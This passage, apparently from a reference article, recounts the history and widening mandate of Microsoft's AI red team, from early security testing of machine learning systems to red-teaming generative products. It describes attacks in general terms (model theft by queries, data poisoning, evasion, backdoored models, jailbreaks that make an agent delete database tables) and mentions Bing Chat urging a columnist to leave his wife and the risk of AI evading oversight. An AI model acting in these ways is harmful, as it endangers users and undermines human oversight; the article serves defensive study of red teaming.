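Siva Kumar and a manager at Google told Tech Brew that a typical project lasted between one and a half and three months. For a sensitive system or one that was not yet public, Pearce contacted the product team and agreed on rules of engagement. For a finished product, he often just looked through the Azure website, set the product up in his own account as a customer would, and attacked it there. In either case, the product team received a report with recommendations.

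Anderson said the team also asked product groups to describe their worst nightmare and then tried to make it happen. This helped the team show why an attack mattered, which Pearce found "really difficult". The danger is obvious when a conventional red team takes over a company's network or copies a database full of personal information, but much less so when an attack makes a model mistake a dog for a cat.

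It is not known how many tests the team ran in these years. Microsoft said in October 2020 that Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning "routinely assesses" critical systems, and in May 2021 that the red team routinely used Counterfit, but it gave no figures. The published cases don't include severity ratings, although Microsoft had a scale for rating attacks on machine learning from 2019. No public record shows whether Microsoft fixed the Azure service, the edge product or the models that produced offensive text. All the tests Microsoft described were successful, so they can't show how often the team failed to break a model.

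The main evidence that the work changed anything inside Microsoft is Siva Kumar's recollection. He said in 2023 that the early findings, with the Azure exercise as his main example, removed any doubts about whether the company needed an AI red team, because people could see that such an attack would be bad for business. His account is plausible, since he had spent 2019 trying to sell the idea, and a threat to paying customers' service is a far better argument than a mislabeled picture of a dog. But he was speaking three years later as the team's founder, and no colleague who had doubted him has publicly confirmed his account. In June 2021, well after the Azure exercise, Pearce still described the team's findings as a "harder sell" than those of conventional red teams.

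## What did the early mandate cover, and when did it widen?

The early team worked on security. In January 2021 Siva Kumar told Microsoft's podcast that Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning had promised the company to help engineers and customers "develop and deploy ML systems securely." Its members attacked Microsoft's systems and turned what they learned into defenses and advice. Siva Kumar called the promise broad, and it did serve a broad group of people, but it covered a narrower range of failures.

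That June, Anderson told Security Unlocked that his group's job was to deal with people who deliberately tried to cause harm. He also counted problems of accuracy and fairness among the risks of machine learning. For example, a translation service may be inaccurate in some languages, and a face detector may work better for some people than for others. His group worked on those problems with others at Microsoft.

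Google's ProFair program started from fairness. Its program manager, Anne Peckham, told Tech Brew in 2022 that her team first looked at what a product was for, who might use it (including unintended users) and what fairness concerns it raised. The team then designed tests around characteristics such as religion, gender and sexual orientation, and sometimes held live sessions to try to break the product together. It might recommend more representative training data or clearer controls for consumers. In the same article, Siva Kumar's examples of his own team's work all concerned security and privacy, such as whether someone could steal a model or reconstruct the private data behind it.

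Later descriptions make the original mandate sound wider. Siva Kumar wrote in his 2025 SC Media column that the mandate was "to use any means necessary to cause AI systems to fail." That fairly describes the team's methods, which included attacks on data and ordinary software as well as models, but it leaves out the limit Anderson described. In January 2025 Microsoft wrote that it had formed the team to address "AI safety and security risks". According to the paper it was announcing, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team at first mainly looked for traditional security vulnerabilities and evasion attacks against classical machine learning, so "safety" was probably a later addition.

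The team did some work outside this limit, though. By June 2021 it had made language models produce racist text, which is closer to what Microsoft now calls responsible AI than to preventing security breaches.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

According to CSO Online, the team at launch focused largely on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of machine learning systems, the three properties that security staff traditionally protect. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) adapted these terms to models. Microsoft employees wrote this taxonomy with Harvard researchers, mostly from the Berkman Klein Center.

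- **Confidentiality** means that only authorized people can get at the data, algorithm and model. Researchers violated it when they used 1,150 queries, in under ten minutes, to copy a credit-risk model hosted by the company BigML.
- **Integrity** means that only authorized people can modify the system. Data poisoning violates it, as in Siva Kumar's 2018 scenario of an attacker who changes patients' drug doses.
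- **Availability** means that authorized people can use the system when they need it. The Azure exercise threatened the availability of other customers' virtual machines.

Evasion does not fit these definitions well. An attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image changes the input but not the model, yet the taxonomy classifies this as an attack on integrity. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) suggests that machine learning failures may fit the three categories poorly enough to justify a more nuanced scheme.

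The taxonomy lists eleven kinds of attack and classifies seven of them as breaking no traditional rule about access. It also lists six failures that need no attacker, such as a model failing on a tilted or noisy image. So Siva Kumar and his co-authors knew about such failures when his group was concentrating on deliberate attacks. They drafted the first version in 2018 and revised it after testing it with teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners.

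### The survey of 28 organizations

Much of the early work was for people outside Microsoft. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) reported on interviews with 28 organizations. At each one, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Only five said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst, who was more worried about phishing and malware, said the subject "looks futuristic".

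Microsoft usually says that 25 of the 28 organizations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The paper's introduction gives the same figure, but its findings report 22 of 25, because three government organizations did not answer the question satisfactorily. Someone may have added those three to the 22. The error barely changes the proportion, which is 88 percent of those who answered and 89 percent of the whole sample. Two of the paper's tables also mistakenly add up to 29 organizations.

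Ten of the organizations were cybersecurity companies, none were startups, and most were based in the United States or Europe. If anything, the number of cybersecurity companies makes the result more striking, because they should have been better prepared than most. Microsoft had an interest in showing that the problem was widespread, but *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a later survey of practitioners, found two of the same attacks, evasion and poisoning, in use.

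In the paper, Siva Kumar and his seven co-authors, all at Microsoft, also explained what they thought a red team was for. They wrote that developers who model threats to their own system can estimate how much damage an attack would do, while an independent team that attacks the system by any means it can find helps establish how likely the attack is. They listed the lack of such testing among the gaps in current practice. They described Facebook as the first company to start an AI red team and said that others had not explored the area.

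This casts doubt on Siva Kumar's later claim to have been first, although the paper may have counted only teams that companies had publicly acknowledged.

### The Threat Matrix and the risk framework

The paper proposed a shared catalogue of attacks, preferably an extension of MITRE's ATT&CK, which security analysts already used to look up hackers' methods. Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in October 2020, with contributions from 11 other organizations. Each column of the matrix names an attacker's goal, such as getting initial access to a system, and lists techniques for achieving it. For example, an attacker who wants access could send a phishing email to a machine learning engineer or plant a backdoor in a model that people download.

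Microsoft said the catalogue started with methods that it and MITRE had vetted as effective against systems in production use. Siva Kumar contrasted the catalogue with the taxonomy, which covered attacks from the research literature and was meant for engineers and policymakers. Analysts have limited time, so it made sense to leave out attacks that had worked only in a laboratory.

One of the case studies fits the rule only loosely, because the researchers did not attack a product in use. Before OpenAI had released the full version of its language model GPT-2, outside researchers built their own version from public datasets and what they knew of its design. Siva Kumar conceded that the copy was less accurate than the original, but it was a useful warning about how much an outsider can reproduce.

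Microsoft also made the threat sound more immediate than its own specialists did. The announcement mentioned a "notable increase" in attacks on commercial systems over four years, without giving numbers. It also quoted a forecast by the research firm Gartner that through 2022, 30 percent of cyberattacks on AI would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. On the podcast, Siva Kumar gave the figure as 30 percent of all cyberattacks, a far larger claim. Anderson was more careful in June 2021, saying that the weaknesses were everywhere but that he had not seen attackers widely using sophisticated algorithms against models, probably because they had easier ways in.

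Microsoft's 2021 risk assessment framework was for organizations that wanted to check their own defenses. It adapts an international security standard, ISO 27001, to each stage of building and running a model. One control requires staff to verify a dataset's cryptographic fingerprint before using it, to check that no one has changed the data. Microsoft warned that an organization with no security program should start elsewhere.

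The framework's sample table of risks gives an idea of what Microsoft considered most pressing. It rates evasion as highly likely with a medium impact, and poisoning as unlikely but with a high impact. The survey results are compatible with these ratings. When the organizations were asked which attack would affect them most, ten chose poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples, the usual means of evasion. They were not asked how likely each attack was. Siva Kumar and his co-authors thought Tay's notoriety might explain the fear of poisoning, and one financial technology company did mention the bot.

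### GPT-4 and Bing Chat

The mandate widened after the team got access to OpenAI's large language model GPT-4 in 2022, before ChatGPT's public release. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that the team's tool "broke", and wrote in his SC Media column that its tools, taxonomy and processes suddenly "did not work" and that the team had to start again.

Neither account gives details of exactly what failed, but Counterfit's design suggests a reason. It kept changing an input until the model gave a wrong answer, which is straightforward for a classifier that must choose between "spam" and "not spam". A chatbot can answer in countless ways, and someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful. The same prompt may also produce a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne told CSO Online that an attack might work once in 100 attempts, or 90 times in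 100. Testers therefore have to find out how often an attack works.

"Start again" is probably too strong, because some of the early conclusions survived. Anderson said in 2021 that attackers would not bother with complicated algorithms while guesswork was enough. Four years later, Siva Kumar reported that his team had searched forums where people swap jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The team found hand-written prompts everywhere, but none of the character strings that researchers generate by algorithm to defeat safety filters.

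Microsoft combined testing for security and for harmful content when it tested Bing Chat, the GPT-4 chatbot it launched in February 2023. In a post that August, Microsoft wrote that dozens of security and responsible AI experts had spent hundreds of hours looking for problems before the release. Responsible AI experts had already tested GPT-4 itself. The experts came from across the company, so the AI red team did not do this work alone. The post describes security testing as one part of a larger responsible AI effort, which suggests that the two groups cooperated but were still distinct.

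Forough Poursabzi, who led the researchers that began working with Siva Kumar's team, contributed to that post. She still belonged to Aether in July 2024, according to Ray. By then the combined team had added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist. The widening therefore began in 2022 and was well established by mid-2024, but no public document gives a date for a formal change to the mandate.

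The team also began to imitate a wider range of attackers. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that in 2019 he would have described his job as emulating government hackers and other advanced attackers. His team now also imitates "a teenager with a potty mouth", who has no technical skill but plenty of time and imagination. Anderson's account suggests that amateurs mattered earlier. In 2021 he gave the example of people who got banned posts past content filters by trial and error, probably without knowing that the filters used machine learning.

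A more fundamental change was to consider users who mean no harm. According to Microsoft's 2023 post, Bing Chat's testers also looked at what it might produce for regular users. Someone in distress may get bad medical advice from a chatbot without trying to trick it, and a team that tested only for attacks would have no reason to test that conversation.

### The team's scope by 2026

The team had a handful of people in 2021. By October 2024, it had carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 generative AI products, according to a January 2025 paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues. Siva Kumar wrote a few months later that these products included all of Microsoft's flagship Copilot assistants and every release of its Phi models.

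Some of the new tests require knowledge that few security engineers have. Before Microsoft releases a foundation model, the team checks that the model won't explain how to make an aerosol of botulinum toxin. The team also simulates users who are grieving or unwell, to see whether a chatbot makes their distress worse. By 2026 the staff included a psychologist and a bioweapons specialist. Fast Company's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios* describes concerns ranging from chemical, biological and nuclear threats to loss of control, in which an AI system evades human oversight.

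In July 2026 Siva Kumar announced an External Red Team Alliance in Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. The company gave unrestricted funding to 18 university labs on six continents and began recruiting outside specialists to take part in tests. The announcement lists misuse, harms in different languages and "alignment failures" among the subjects of AI red teaming. According to the announcement, some of these subjects require more expertise than any single internal team has.

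### Objections to the broad meaning

AI red teaming now includes tasks as different as copying a spam filter and asking a psychologist to judge how a chatbot treats users. Michael Feffer and colleagues objected to this vagueness in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), after reviewing industry cases and the research literature. They found that exercises differed in what they tested, who did the testing and what happened to the results, and that the purpose was often unclear. They accepted that companies might be doing good work in private, but argued that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater".

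Microsoft's own promises are open to this criticism. In an August 2023 post, the company repeated a commitment by its president, Brad Smith, that all high-risk AI systems would go through independent red teaming before deployment. The post does not define "high-risk" or say how independent the testers must be. The hundreds of hours spent on Bing Chat also did not prevent an embarrassing launch. Within days, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

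In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Subhabrata Majumdar and colleagues argued instead that AI red teaming had become too narrow, because testers concentrated on flaws in individual models and neglected how models, users and institutions affect one another. This criticism applies less well to Microsoft's team, which tests whole products as well as the models inside them. For Bing Chat, for example, the entire search experience was in scope.

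In their paper, Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge the skepticism about red teaming. They answer the charge of vagueness with a standard way of describing each finding, which records the system, the person involved (an attacker or an ordinary user), the method, the weakness and the effect. They also distinguish red teaming, which looks for new kinds of failure, from benchmarks, which measure known ones. They say that securing AI systems will never be complete.

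This is a good answer for the team's own work. Keeping security and harmful content together also makes practical sense, because the same techniques often serve both. Siva Kumar's team has found that jailbreaks, best known for getting past content filters, can also make an AI system delete tables from a database. A team that tested only for offensive text might never discover this.

But a clear internal record doesn't help customers who hear only that Microsoft has red-teamed a product. Feffer and colleagues' objection still holds for them, because they can't tell which harms the team looked for or how hard it tried. Those details matter more now that the mandate is so broad. Siva Kumar wrote in 2025 that the industry understands better how to handle traditional security failures than psychosocial harms. A deleted database table is easy to recognize, but two psychologists may disagree about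 whether a chatbot has made a grieving person feel worse.
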